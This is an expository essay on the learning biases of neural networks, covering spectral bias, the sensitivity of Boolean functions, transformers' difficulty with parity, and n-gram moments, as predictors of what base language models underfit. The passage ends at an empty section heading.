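# Simplicity and spectral bias as predictors of what base language models underfit

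## What a base model estimates and how its errors can have a pattern

A base language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Engineers train it on an enormous body of text, with prediction as the only goal. Can anyone tell in advance where its predictions will be wrong?

Many different functions can fit the same data, and gradient descent, which adjusts a neural network's weights in small steps to reduce its error, tends to find simple ones. If this carries over to text, a base model should capture the simple regularities of language well, perhaps too well, and miss part of the complicated ones. Testing this requires defining what the model estimates and how to measure its errors.

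### Next-token prediction

A language model reads text as tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models miscount the letters in "DEEPSEEK" partly because the word reaches them as D/EEP/SEE/K. After any context, the model outputs a next-token distribution, which gives a probability for each token in its vocabulary. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities the model gives each token after the ones before it.

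During training, the penalty at each position in a passage from the corpus is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.6 gives a penalty of about 0.51 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. The average penalty is the cross-entropy, which gradient descent reduces.

What would a perfect score look like? Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, starts from the exact answer. If the network could represent any function at all, the lowest cross-entropy on the training corpus would belong to the empirical next-token distribution:

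$$p(\text{token} \mid \text{context}) = \frac{\text{count}(\text{context followed by token})}{\text{count}(\text{context})}$$

If "salt and" occurs a thousand times and "pepper" follows it seven hundred times, the answer is 0.7.

For most contexts, however, this table of counts is nearly useless. The models that Izzo studied read up to 2,048 tokens at a time, and a string of even twenty tokens seldom occurs twice in a corpus except inside a longer duplicate. Izzo estimates that at most about 1% of randomly drawn training contexts escape this problem. For the rest, the table puts all its probability on the single continuation that followed the context in the corpus. People also keep writing sentences that nobody has written before. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, contrast a grammatical sentence about a park pond full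 of Diet Coke with a string of garbled half-words. Probably neither has ever occurred in any sample of English, so both have a count of zero, but any reader can tell that the sentence is more likely.

So the corpus does not determine what a model should predict in a new context. The model's prediction there depends on the network's tendency to learn some functions over others that fit the data equally well. Researchers call this tendency a learning bias. A simplicity bias is a learning bias towards functions that are simple by some stated measure.

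### Base models and assistants

The chatbots that most people have used are base models that developers have trained further, in a stage called post-training. Developers train the model on examples of good answers and often use reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that human or automatic judges rate highly. A base model's probabilities estimate how text continues, but after post-training they also partly reflect which outputs would be rated highly.

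Base and post-trained models differ measurably. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, ran over 650 evaluations on models of both kinds, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They sampled fifty answers to each question and checked calibration, meaning whether answers a model gave 70% of the time were right about 70% of the time. Base models were well calibrated in nearly all the evaluations where they answered directly instead of reasoning step by step first. Many post-trained models were overconfident. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, compared base models with their instruction-tuned versions on Wikipedia passages, stories and code. Tuning made the output less varied and raised the log loss on human-written text. A quirk in an assistant's prose may therefore come entirely from post-training,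 so it is weak evidence of what a model fails to learn from prediction.

### Measuring a miss

If only three tokens, "hot", "warm" and "cold", could follow the context "Straight from the oven, the bread was", their true probabilities might be 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. A model that gives them 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15 underestimates "hot" by 0.1 and overestimates each of the other two by 0.05.

One measure is the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), the average extra log loss from using the model's probabilities $q$ in place of the true ones $p$:

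$$D_{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i} = 0.7 \ln\frac{0.7}{0.6} + 0.2 \ln\frac{0.2}{0.25} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.15} \approx 0.023 \text{ nats}$$

Even a perfect model would have a loss of about 0.802 nats per token here, because the text itself is uncertain. This minimum is the entropy of the true distribution. The imperfect model has a loss of 0.825, and the difference is the KL divergence, which is the only part of the loss that training can reduce.

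The other measure is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences, here ½(0.1 + 0.05 + 0.05) = 0.1. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. It also equals the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event, which here is 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1 for "hot".

The two measures weigh rare tokens very differently. Suppose a token has a true probability of one in a thousand and the model gives it one in a hundred thousand. This adds 0.0046 nats to the KL sum, a fifth of the total in the bread example, but only 0.0005 to the total variation distance. A model can therefore look excellent by total variation distance even when it underestimates the tail of the distribution, an error that KL divergence reflects more strongly.

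Neither number shows the direction of the error. To find it, we can compare the model's probabilities with the average over similar contexts. Suppose that across all contexts of this general kind, the three tokens occur with frequencies 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. The mention of the oven raises the probability of "hot" from 0.3 to 0.7. The model's probabilities of 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15 are a quarter of the way from the true probabilities back to the average. This error is called flattening. The model has learned that things straight from the oven are hot, but it applies this regularity at three quarters of its true strength. A second model with probabilities of 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05 overshoots by the same quarter, which is called exaggeration. Its total variation distance is also 0.1, and its KL divergence is 0.033 nats. Exaggeration also includes applying a regularity where it does not hold, as when a model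 gives "hot" a probability of 0.7 for bread that has been out of the oven since morning.

Flattening a regularity can make the predicted distribution less even. Suppose "pepper" nearly always follows "salt and", but in chemistry texts the next word is often "water". A model that flattens the chemistry cue will give "pepper" too much probability and be more confident than if it had used the cue fully. The same error can be described as flattening the chemistry cue or exaggerating the stock phrase, depending on which regularity is being discussed.

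### Why the average error says so little

A natural way to score a model is to take real text and ask whether the model rates it too high or too low. LeBrun and colleagues define the error on a sentence in this way, as the log of the model's probability minus the log of the true one. In the bread example the errors are −0.154 for "hot", +0.223 for "warm" and +0.405 for "cold". The model over-rates two tokens out of three. But "hot" is what turns up 70% of the time, and the average error, weighted by how often each token occurs, is −0.023. That is the KL divergence with its sign reversed, and it always will be:

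$$\sum_i p_i \log \frac{q_i}{p_i} = -D_{KL}(p \,\|\, q) \le 0$$

with equality only when the two distributions are identical. The reason is short. Under the true distribution the ratio $q/p$ cannot average more than 1, and the average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average.

The second model, which exaggerates, errs in the opposite direction from the first on every token, but its average error is still negative, at −0.033. A model whose errors are pure noise also has a negative average error. Over a hundred tokens, an average error of −0.023 per token adds up to about −2.3, so the text typically gets about a tenth of its true probability. The sign reverses when a model scores its own output. The first model, for example, overestimates the log probability of its own text by an average of 0.024 nats per token.

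The fact that a language model under-rates human text thus shows only that the model is imperfect, and the size of the average shows how imperfect. Only the pattern of errors can point to a cause. This pattern consists of which texts the model under-rates most and where the missing probability goes. LeBrun and colleagues, for example, report that models under-rate rarer sentences more severely.

### How much theory can say in advance

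Some errors can be predicted by counting how often facts appear in training. Kalai and colleagues consider facts with no pattern behind them, such as birthdays. A person's name doesn't help anyone guess the date, so a model can answer reliably only if it saw the fact often enough. They prove that, up to small correction terms, a calibrated base model must generate errors on such facts at a rate no lower than the share of them that appear exactly once in training. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, the model should get at least 20% wrong. This prediction can be made in advance without using anything about how a neural network works. For the same reason, it doesn't predict the direction of the errors, and the wrong birthdays could fall anywhere in the calendar.

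The limits of a particular kind of model can give its errors a direction. Kalai and colleagues also discuss the trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it. "She lost it and was completely out of" should end with "her mind", and the same sentence with "He" should end with "his mind", but the pronoun is outside the two-word window. If both sentences are equally common, the model can do no better than split its probability evenly between the two endings, and half of its endings will be wrong. This averaging over a long-range regularity is predictable from the width of the window.

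A modern network has no such narrow window, so any flattening has to come from what it learns. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that training should limit such errors by leaving no "easy wins", meaning simple corrections that would reduce the loss. If a model were 70% confident on some class of questions but right only 60% of the time, lowering the probability of its favoured answer whenever its confidence is 70% would be one such correction. They prove that a model is calibrated exactly when no correction of this kind helps. They assume that training finds every easily learned correction, and offer partial theoretical support for this along with the calibration results above.

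If the argument holds, it rules out uniform flattening. A single adjustment could correct a model that pulled its predictions in every context a quarter of the way towards one common average, and training would presumably have found that adjustment. Selective flattening is still possible. The trigram model gives "her" and "his" half each, and each is right half the time, so the model is perfectly calibrated even though its predictions do not depend on the pronoun. Good calibration in base models is therefore compatible with large losses of structure, as long as the structure is hard to learn, and simplicity helps determine what counts as hard.

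### Three readings of a pattern

Suppose a base model gives "hot" too little probability after text about the oven. The error may be random, because the corpus held a limited sample of such sentences and training starts from random weights and takes the text in random order. Another run might have given "hot" too much probability. Comparing separately trained copies, as Izzo does, gives an idea of how large the random error is.

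The shortfall may instead come from a learning bias toward simpler functions. The word "oven" appears several tokens earlier, and a function that depends on it only partly is simpler than one that uses it fully. If this bias is the cause, every training run should err in the same direction, and so should predictions about trains or tax law when the deciding cue is equally distant or complicated.

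The remaining possibility is that the model has something like a character, a consistent bias that follows subject matter or tone and has little to do with how complex the cue is. A model biased toward moderate outcomes would underestimate the probability of "hot" for bread, but also of ecstatic film reviews and bitter divorces, even when the previous sentence makes them obvious.

### Two meanings of "frequency"

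Work on simplicity uses the word "frequency" in two unrelated senses. One is how rapidly a function varies with its input, and the other is how often a word appears in text. The claims that networks learn low frequencies first and that they learn high-frequency words first can therefore both be true, although they sound contradictory.

Spectral bias is the tendency of neural networks to fit the low-frequency parts of a function before the high-frequency parts. Frequency here means how fast the function varies as its input changes, so a gentle slope has low frequency and a rapid ripple has high frequency. For text, a rough analogue of a ripple is a prediction that flips whenever one token changes.

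In the second slogan, "frequency" means how often a word occurs. By Zipf's law, the *k*th most common word has a frequency roughly proportional to 1/*k*, which leaves a very long tail of rare words. *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models* (2025) examines why this tail slows plain gradient descent. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) reports that models learn common tokens early in training and rare ones much later.

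How common a word is does not determine how sharply its probability changes with context. "Benzene" is rare, but its probability depends mostly on whether the text is about chemistry, which changes slowly from one sentence to the next. "Her" is very common, and its probability can change a lot when a single pronoun in the context changes.

A model can also underestimate rare words for reasons unrelated to simplicity. *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens* (Kar, 2026) traces one to Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent. On most training steps a rare token is absent and its score gets a small push down; on the few steps where it appears, its score gets a large push up. Adam divides each push by a running estimate of recent push sizes. That estimate peaks when the token appears, so the upward push shrinks the most. In a small model trained on synthetic data, Adam with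 a short memory for past pushes typically left rare tokens with about 7% of the probability their frequency warranted. A longer memory almost removed the shortfall. Kar leaves open whether the effect is measurable in large models, where the huge batches of text in each training step should confine it to extremely rare tokens. It would still be a learning bias with a predictable direction, but it would not be evidence of a bias toward smooth functions.

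## Why networks fit smooth, insensitive functions first

A short calculation shows why spectral bias occurs, at least in a simplified kind of network, and how flattening can arise during training.

### How an error shrinks

Take a network that turns each input $x$ into one number $f(x)$. On training example $i$ the target is $y_i$ and the error is $e_i = f(x_i) - y_i$. Gradient descent adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce half the sum of the squared errors. Every output depends on the same weights, so a step that corrects the output for example $j$ also moves the output for example $i$. The strength of this side effect is

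$$K_{ij} = \nabla_\theta f(x_i) \cdot \nabla_\theta f(x_j)$$

where $\nabla_\theta f(x_i)$ lists how much the output for $x_i$ changes with each weight. If two inputs have similar lists, correcting one drags the other along. Adding up these effects over all the examples gives the rate at which each error changes, with $\eta$ for the learning rate and $t$ for training time:

$$\frac{de_i}{dt} = -\eta \sum_j K_{ij}\, e_j$$

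The table of numbers $K$ is a kernel, a measure of how similar the network treats two inputs as being. It normally changes during training. In a very wide network, however, each weight moves so little that $K$ stays almost constant. This is the linearised or "lazy" regime, and the constant $K$ is the neural tangent kernel. The equation then has an exact solution. Certain patterns of error, the eigenvectors of $K$, keep their shape while they shrink. (If the inputs form a continuum, these patterns are eigenfunctions.) Each pattern has its own eigenvalue $\lambda_i$, and the amount $c_i$ of that pattern left in the error is

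$$c_i(t) = c_i(0)\, e^{-\eta \lambda_i t}$$

Suppose two inputs, A and B, are very similar, so that the kernel is 0.505 between each input and itself and 0.495 between A and B. If both outputs are too low by the same amount, correcting A's output also helps correct B's. The effects add, so this shared error has eigenvalue 0.505 + 0.495 = 1. If A's output is too low by as much as B's is too high, correcting A's output makes B's worse. The effects nearly cancel, so this opposite error has eigenvalue 0.505 − 0.495 = 0.01.

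When $\eta t$ reaches 5, the shared error has shrunk to $e^{-5}$, or 0.7%, of its starting size, while the opposite error is still at $e^{-0.05}$, or 95%. The opposite error would take a hundred times as long to reach 0.7%.

Suppose the target is 1 for A and 0 for B, and the network initially outputs 0 for both. At $\eta t = 5$ it outputs about 0.52 for A and 0.47 for B. It has learned the average of the two targets almost perfectly but hardly anything about the difference between them. This is flattening as defined earlier, and the only cause is that training stopped too soon for the network to learn this distinction.

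When many inputs lie along a line, errors that neighbours share vary slowly along it, and errors that alternate between neighbours vary rapidly. As long as nearby inputs have similar gradients, the slowly varying errors have larger eigenvalues and so shrink faster during training than the rapidly varying ones, which is spectral bias.

The formula assumes squared error, whereas language models train on cross-entropy. The same kernel still appears in the equations, but the parts of the error no longer shrink independently. The formula also gives only the order in which those parts shrink. Any part with a positive eigenvalue eventually disappears, so lasting underfitting needs a further cause, such as limited training time, too few examples or too small a network.

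### Sine waves, digits and flowers

The same order appeared in a network of ordinary size. In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2019) trained a network with six layers of 256 units on a sum of ten sine waves, which completed 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 50 cycles between 0 and 1. They trained it for 80,000 steps on 200 evenly spaced points, using all the points in every step. The network fitted the slow waves first. It did so even in a second version where the fastest wave had ten times the amplitude of the slowest, so that fitting the fastest would have removed a hundred times as much squared error as fitting the slowest.

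Rahaman and colleagues then nudged all the weights of trained networks in random directions. The high-frequency waves degraded under smaller nudges than the low-frequency ones. They concluded that weights must be precisely tuned to express high frequencies, and that the settings that do so occupy only a small volume of the space of possible weights. Work on transformers has since reached a similar conclusion using other methods.

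Part of their explanation concerns the activation function, the nonlinear function that each unit applies to its input. Their networks used ReLU, which passes positive numbers through unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The output of a ReLU network is made of straight pieces joined together, and these pieces must be steep to produce a rapid ripple. The size of the weights limits how steep they can be, and weights grow only gradually during training. In the experiments, the weights grew as the network fitted higher frequencies.

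Frequencies are harder to study in images, because even a small picture of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, and computing frequencies in 784 dimensions is impractical. Rahaman and colleagues worked around this by training a network to tell apart two classes of digit from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They added a wave to the labels that rose and fell with the overall magnitude of the pixel values. A slow wave worsened the network's performance on clean held-out images, but a fast wave hardly changed its best score, even at a larger amplitude. With the fast wave, the held-out error fell early in training and rose again later, because the network learned the digits first and the wave afterwards.

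These experiments are good evidence that the order holds for inputs with hundreds of dimensions. They are weaker evidence about what image networks underfit in practice, because the experimenters added the high-frequency part themselves. The experiments don't show which natural distinctions between images are high-frequency.

The shape of the data also affects how easily a network learns high frequencies. Rahaman and colleagues placed inputs along a flower-shaped closed curve in the plane and varied the number of petals from zero (a plain circle) upwards. The target was again a sum of sine waves, measured along the curve, with frequencies from 20 to 200. With more petals, the network learned the high frequencies more easily, because a function can vary slowly across the plane and still vary rapidly along a curve that winds back and forth through it. For example, a hiker on a zigzag path may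 cross the same straight border fifty times, so the country changes often along the path even though the map shows one simple border.

Whether a function is high-frequency depends on how its input is represented. This makes predictions about text difficult, because a language model transforms its tokens through many layers, and a pattern that changes abruptly with the raw tokens may change smoothly with the representations those layers compute.

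### What the theory proves

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning*, turned the kernel argument into a theorem about networks of finite width. They considered networks with two layers of weights and ReLU activations, trained by plain gradient descent on squared error. Take the part of the error that lies along the eigenfunctions with the largest eigenvalues, down to some eigenvalue $\lambda$. After $T$ steps, this part is at most

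$$2(1-\lambda)^T \times \text{its counterpart in the target} \; + \; \epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small tolerance that the user of the theorem chooses. The theorem holds for any target function, however jagged, provided the network is wide enough and has enough examples. Smaller eigenvalues require more of both. A narrow network can therefore learn the smooth part of a target well even if it is too narrow to fit the whole.

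Even with unlimited training time, a network would need more examples to learn more complicated functions. For inputs spread evenly over a sphere in many dimensions, the eigenfunctions are spherical harmonics, the sphere's equivalent of sine waves, which come in degrees from 0 upwards. If the sphere has dimension $d$, there are on the order of $d^{k-1}$ independent harmonics of degree below $k$. A training set with fewer examples than that cannot determine the coefficients of all of them, whatever the training method.

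Because of the architecture in this setting, every odd degree above 1 has an eigenvalue of exactly zero, so in the lazy regime these networks would never learn a harmonic of degree 3, although they learn degree 4 slowly. Cao and colleagues left those odd degrees out of their experiment, which trained a network with 4,096 hidden units on 1,000 examples of a target mixing degrees 1, 2 and 4. The network fitted these degrees in that order, even when the higher ones had larger weight. Lower degrees also came first when the inputs were spread unevenly over the sphere, where the harmonics are no longer exact eigenfunctions.

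All of this assumes lazy training, in which the kernel hardly changes. Cao and colleagues leave spectral bias outside that regime to future work. If a language model develops new internal features during training, its kernel changes, so the eigenvalues at the start may not predict the order in which it fits functions later.

### A network without the bias

Gradient descent doesn't always produce spectral bias. In *On the Activation Function Dependence of the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Hong, Siegel and colleagues (2022) removed it by replacing the ReLU activation function with the Hat function, a triangular bump that rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0.

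ReLU networks fit smooth functions first because their units overlap so much. Once a ReLU unit switches on, it affects the output at every larger input. Neighbouring units therefore have nearly the same effect, and producing a sharp local change requires many of them to cancel almost exactly. A Hat unit affects only a narrow interval. Hong and colleagues analysed a one-dimensional network with $n$ units in which training changes only the output weights. With ReLU, the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest grows like $n^4$, which is on the order of a hundred million for a hundred units. With a suitably scaled Hat function, the ratio stays bounded as $n$ grows, so all parts of the error shrink at comparable speeds.

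They then trained full networks with one hidden layer of 8,000 units on the sum of three sine waves. Networks with ReLU or tanh (a smooth S-shaped function) showed spectral bias, but the Hat network did not. They report similar results for deeper networks and real data. Networks with a sinusoidal activation also showed spectral bias, although one might expect them to fit ripples easily.

The usual activations in language models are closer to ReLU than to Hat, since they don't return to zero for large positive inputs. But this is only a weak reason to expect the same bias, because language models also contain attention, which none of these experiments included.

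### From waves to strings of symbols

Text has no obvious frequencies, because there is no continuous scale along which "cat" gradually becomes "tax". Strings of bits have the same problem, but functions called parities can take the place of sine waves. If each bit is written as +1 or −1, a parity is the product of the bits at a chosen set of positions. It is +1 if the number of −1s at those positions is even and −1 if it is odd. Every function on bit strings can be written as a weighted sum of parities in exactly one way. The degree of the function is the number of bits in the largest parity with a nonzero weight.

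The kernel calculation also applies to bit strings. Suppose the kernel between two strings halves with every bit in which they differ. Its eigenvectors are then the parities, and each additional bit in a parity divides its eigenvalue by three, so a parity of three bits takes nine times as long to learn as a single bit. A parity of forty bits takes $3^{39}$ times as long, or about four billion billion, so in practice the network never learns it.

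For functions on bit strings, the counterpart of smoothness is low sensitivity. A function's sensitivity at an input is the number of single-bit flips that would change its output, and its average sensitivity is the mean over all inputs.

Flipping any bit changes three-bit parity, so its average sensitivity is 3. Three-bit majority returns whichever symbol occurs more often. In the two strings whose bits all agree, no single flip changes the majority. In the other six, flipping either of the two matching bits changes it, so the average sensitivity is (2 × 0 + 6 × 2)/8 = 1.5.

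Degree and sensitivity are two views of the same thing. Written as a sum of parities, majority is

$$\text{maj}(x) = \tfrac12 x_1 + \tfrac12 x_2 + \tfrac12 x_3 - \tfrac12 x_1 x_2 x_3$$

For functions with outputs of +1 and −1, average sensitivity is the sum of each squared coefficient times the number of bits in its parity. For majority that gives ¼ + ¼ + ¼ + ¾ = 1.5, as before.

The formula also shows that if a network has learned only the low-degree part of majority, its three single-bit terms, its output still has the right sign on all eight strings. The output is too small in magnitude when the vote is split and too large when the vote is unanimous. Three-bit parity has only a degree-3 term, and all its lower-degree coefficients are zero, so a network that has learned only those coefficients outputs zero for every string.

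The gap widens with length. For 101 bits, the average sensitivity is 101 for parity and about 8 for majority. The function that returns the first bit has a sensitivity of 1 at any length.

### Transformers against older networks

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer passes information between positions by attention, which takes weighted averages over the whole input. Its main predecessor, the LSTM, reads one symbol at a time and updates a running memory. In *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022) compared the sensitivity of the two architectures, measured as the share of single-bit flips that change the output. Parity scores 1 on this measure, and a function chosen at random scores about ½.

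The first experiments used untrained networks, mostly on strings of 20 bits. When the starting weights were drawn from a wide range, the transformers clustered near zero sensitivity much more than the LSTMs did. With the smaller starting weights used in practice, both had low sensitivity, and the transformers' was somewhat lower.

Next they gave the networks 1,000 random strings of 40 bits, with labels assigned by coin flip, and trained each network until it got every label right. Because the labels had no pattern to learn, whatever a trained network did on other strings came from its learning bias. Sensitivity rose gradually during training in both kinds of network, and the transformers consistently ended with lower sensitivity than the LSTMs.

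The difference between LSTMs and transformers showed in what they could learn. LSTMs easily learned to generalise the parity of all 40 bits from 30,000 training examples, while transformers struggled even to fit the data. When the answer was the parity of only four of the 40 bits, transformers generalised well, but LSTMs memorised the training set and did little better than chance on new strings. Transformers also reached perfect accuracy on clean test strings when 5 to 20% of the training labels were wrong.

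Bhattamishra and colleagues say that low-sensitivity bias does not directly explain the success with four relevant bits. Their evidence is also weaker outside fixed-length bit strings. On related tasks with strings of varying length, transformers and LSTMs performed about equally well. On two collections of film reviews labelled by sentiment, both kinds of network again moved from lower to higher sensitivity during training, but the transformers did not end up with lower sensitivity than the LSTMs.

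### Why parity solutions are brittle

Researchers have built a transformer by hand that computes parity, in principle at any length, but they could not train a transformer to reach that solution. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) explains this failure by the shape of the loss as a function of the weights.

Hahn and Rofin's argument starts from attention. If a transformer spreads its attention over $n$ symbols, flipping one bit changes the average by only about $1/n$. For parity, that flip must reverse the output, so the network has to magnify a tiny difference. Layer normalisation, a standard component, can do this because it divides the numbers at each position by their spread, which magnifies small differences enormously when the spread is close to zero. They prove that a transformer whose average sensitivity grows in proportion to $n$ needs either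 ever larger weights or ever stronger magnification as inputs get longer.

Strong magnification requires a spread very near zero, and a small random change to the weights will usually spoil that. The magnification then collapses and the sensitivity goes with it. Their main theorem puts a number on the damage. For a sufficiently wide transformer with outputs of +1 and −1, a random change to the weights, however small, alters the output on long enough inputs by a mean squared amount of at least roughly

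$$\frac{\text{average sensitivity}}{n}$$

For parity the bound is 1, the value you would get by replacing every correct answer with zero. A transformer that computes parity on long inputs therefore sits in an extremely steep and narrow minimum of the loss. For majority, whose sensitivity grows only like $\sqrt n$, the bound shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows.

In experiments on inputs of 4 to 30 bits, the steepness around trained solutions rose steadily with input length for parity. It stayed orders of magnitude lower and increased little for majority, the first bit and the mean of the bits. During training on 25-bit parity, the transformers' loss dropped suddenly, and the steepness jumped at the same moment.

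They also tested generalisation on random functions of ten bits. A transformer trained on 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible strings filled in the rest with a function less sensitive than the true one. The smaller the training set, the lower the sensitivity. This may be their most useful result for predicting flattening, because the transformer filled the gaps in its data smoothly even though it had ample expressive power and training time.

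The theorem applies in the limit of very long inputs and doesn't give the length at which problems begin. It covers encoders, which see the whole input at once, while a language model reads each token using only the ones before it. And it describes the loss around a solution, not the path that training takes. To conclude that steep minima make learning fail, Hahn and Rofin must also assume that gradient descent tends to find flat minima, for which they cite other work. Training can still reach a steep minimum at moderate lengths, as the sudden drop in loss on 25-bit parity shows.

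### The space of possible transformers

Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, ask how much of weight space computes a sensitive function. They count the strings for which flipping any one bit leaves the output unchanged. Parity has no such strings, while majority has a very large number because most strings are not close to a tie.

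Suppose someone draws all the weights of a transformer at random from a bounded range. Kövér and colleagues prove that, with probability 1, for every sufficiently large length $N$ the transformer has at least

$$N^{\frac{D-1}{2L} - 5}$$

of these completely insensitive strings, where $D$ is the width of the network and $L$ the number of layers. The weight settings that compute parity at all lengths therefore have zero volume, and a random draw will miss them. This isn't just because most functions are insensitive. A function chosen at random from all functions on long bit strings has at least one completely insensitive string only about 63% of the time.

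For long inputs, the theorem rules out the function that returns the first bit as firmly as it rules out parity. Flipping that bit always changes the answer, so this function has no completely insensitive strings either. But transformers learn it reliably at moderate lengths, as Kövér and colleagues confirm in their own experiments.

By a rough calculation, a "sufficiently large" $N$ can be in the hundreds. Hahn and Rofin describe one common language model as having 32 layers and a width of 4,096. The exponent for that model is about 59, and $N^{59}$ exceeds the total number of $N$-bit strings until $N$ reaches roughly 530. The guarantee cannot apply to a model of that size below that length, and it may start to apply only far above it.

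The proof covers only random weights, so Kövér and colleagues claim more than it shows when they call such functions "provably unlearnable". Training does not draw weights at random, but they argue that it inherits the bias, since a Bayesian learner that starts with zero probability on a set of weights can never raise it, and other work links the volume of a solution to how well networks generalise. They also acknowledge that training is not exactly Bayesian inference. Their trained transformers failed to reach the correct sensitivities for parity but succeeded on majority, which supports the argument but does not prove that training inherits the bias.

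The experiments suggest that, in practice, parity becomes gradually harder to learn as inputs get longer. Bhattamishra and colleagues found that small transformers could learn it at lengths up to 20 but struggled at 40, and Hahn and Rofin obtained working solutions at lengths up to 30. The theory does not predict these particular lengths.

### Sensitive functions in ordinary text

Most of the information a base model has to extract from a context has low sensitivity. Topic, language and tone depend on many words that each contribute a little, much like a majority vote, so changing one word rarely matters. The choice between "her mind" and "his mind" in the earlier example behaves like the function that returns the first bit: only one word decides it, so its sensitivity stays low however long the sentence is. Distance may still make such a cue hard to use, but its sensitivity is no reason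 to expect difficulty. Predictions from the last word or two almost necessarily have low sensitivity because they depend on so few words, which is consistent with language models learning short-range word statistics early.

Exact arithmetic, by contrast, is sensitive to small changes in the input. In "4,317 + 2,865 + 908 =", the last digit of the answer is 0, and changing the final digit of any of the three numbers would change it. With thirty numbers in the column, there would be thirty such digits. Divisibility by 3, the rule in one of the controlled experiments described later, depends on the sum of all a number's digits. Exact counts are sensitive too, since adding or removing any item changes whether a list has 17 entries or 18, though it seldom changes whether "about twenty" is a fair description. A base model should therefore learn the approximate size of a total much more easily than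 its last digit or its remainder after division.

Natural language contains few long parities. Stacked negations come close, since each extra "not" reverses the meaning, but people rarely stack more than two or three. Bhattamishra and colleagues note that practical language tasks usually have much lower sensitivity than parity, and that the sentiment of a review often depends on a few words.

Applying average sensitivity to text takes some judgement, though, because the measure counts every bit string equally, while most ways of swapping one token in a real sentence produce something nobody would write. For text, the measure should reflect how often the deciding tokens vary in contexts found in real text. The way the input is presented also matters, as it did with the flower-shaped curves. If a tokeniser stores "48" as a single token, a model can learn that this token is even. But when the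 tokeniser splits a long number into many tokens, the model needs all of them to tell whether the number is divisible by 3.

Writing out intermediate steps can make a sensitive function easier to learn. Hahn and Rofin trained a transformer to write out the parity of the first bit, then of the first two, and so on. Each new answer depends only on the previous answer and the next bit, so its sensitivity stays bounded. The steepness of the loss stayed low even for strings of about 300 bits. Whether a model can express a function is therefore a poor guide to whether it will learn it, which can depend on how the training text presents the function. For example, long sums are easier for a base model to learn from text that includes running totals than from text that gives only the final total, because running totals break the problem into easy steps.

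## Language models learn short-range word statistics before longer patterns

Early in training, networks rely on simple statistics of their examples, and they start to use more complicated ones later. In text, the simple statistics are how often single words and short runs of words occur. Researchers call this tendency the distributional simplicity bias. It is related to spectral bias, which concerns the order in which a network fits the parts of a function.

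### Word counts as moments

N-gram statistics record how often each run of *n* consecutive tokens occurs. Unigram statistics cover single tokens, bigram statistics cover neighbouring pairs, and trigram statistics cover runs of three. A bigram model predicts each token from only the one before it, so it gives "pepper" the same modest probability after "salt and" as after any other "and".

Statisticians summarise the distribution of numerical data, such as pixel brightness, by its moments, which are averages of products. A first-order moment is the average of a single quantity. A second-order moment is the average of two quantities multiplied together, and shows whether two pixels tend to be bright together. Higher-order moments are averages of three or more quantities multiplied together.

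Words have no brightness to multiply, but Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, prove that n-gram statistics are the moments of text. Let $x_{1,\text{salt}}$ be 1 if the first token of a text is "salt" and 0 otherwise, and let $x_{2,\text{and}}$ be 1 if the second token is "and". The average of $x_{1,\text{salt}}$ over many texts is the share that begin with "salt", which is a unigram frequency. The product of the two numbers is 1 only when both are 1, so

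$$\mathbb{E}[x_{1,\text{salt}}\; x_{2,\text{and}}] = P(\text{the text begins "salt and"})$$

which is a bigram frequency. Multiplying three such numbers gives a trigram frequency, and so on. Belrose and colleagues also prove that if two bodies of text have the same n-gram statistics up to length *k*, they still have the same moments up to order *k* after a network has turned their tokens into vectors.

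The order of a moment is the number of tokens involved, regardless of how far apart they are. The theorem therefore also covers tokens with gaps between them, such as "the" followed two places later by "dog". A link between "she" and a "her" ten words later is second-order but long-range. Experiments that use only consecutive tokens cannot distinguish order from distance.

Belrose and colleagues argue informally that models should learn low-order statistics first. They expand the expected loss as a Taylor series, in which each moment is multiplied by a derivative of the loss and divided by a factorial that grows quickly with the moment's order. If the derivatives are well behaved at the start of training, the low-order terms account for most of the loss, so gradient descent probably works on them first. This argument makes the learning sequence plausible but doesn't prove it.

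### Imitation photographs

The idea came from image classification. Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, trained a network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. They also trained copies with the same starting weights on three imitations of the set. The crudest imitation preserved only the mean and covariance of the pixels in each class. For about 50 training steps, the copy trained on it classified real photographs as accurately as the original network did. The copy trained on a more realistic imitation matched the original for about 1,000 steps, and the copy trained on the most realistic one for about 2,000. So during the first 50 steps, the original network gained no accuracy from anything in the photographs beyond means and covariances.

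Refinetti and colleagues tracked the process mathematically in a single artificial neuron trained to separate two classes. Its weights first aligned with the difference between the class means, then adjusted for the covariances, and only later reflected fourth-order statistics.

### Language models on random text

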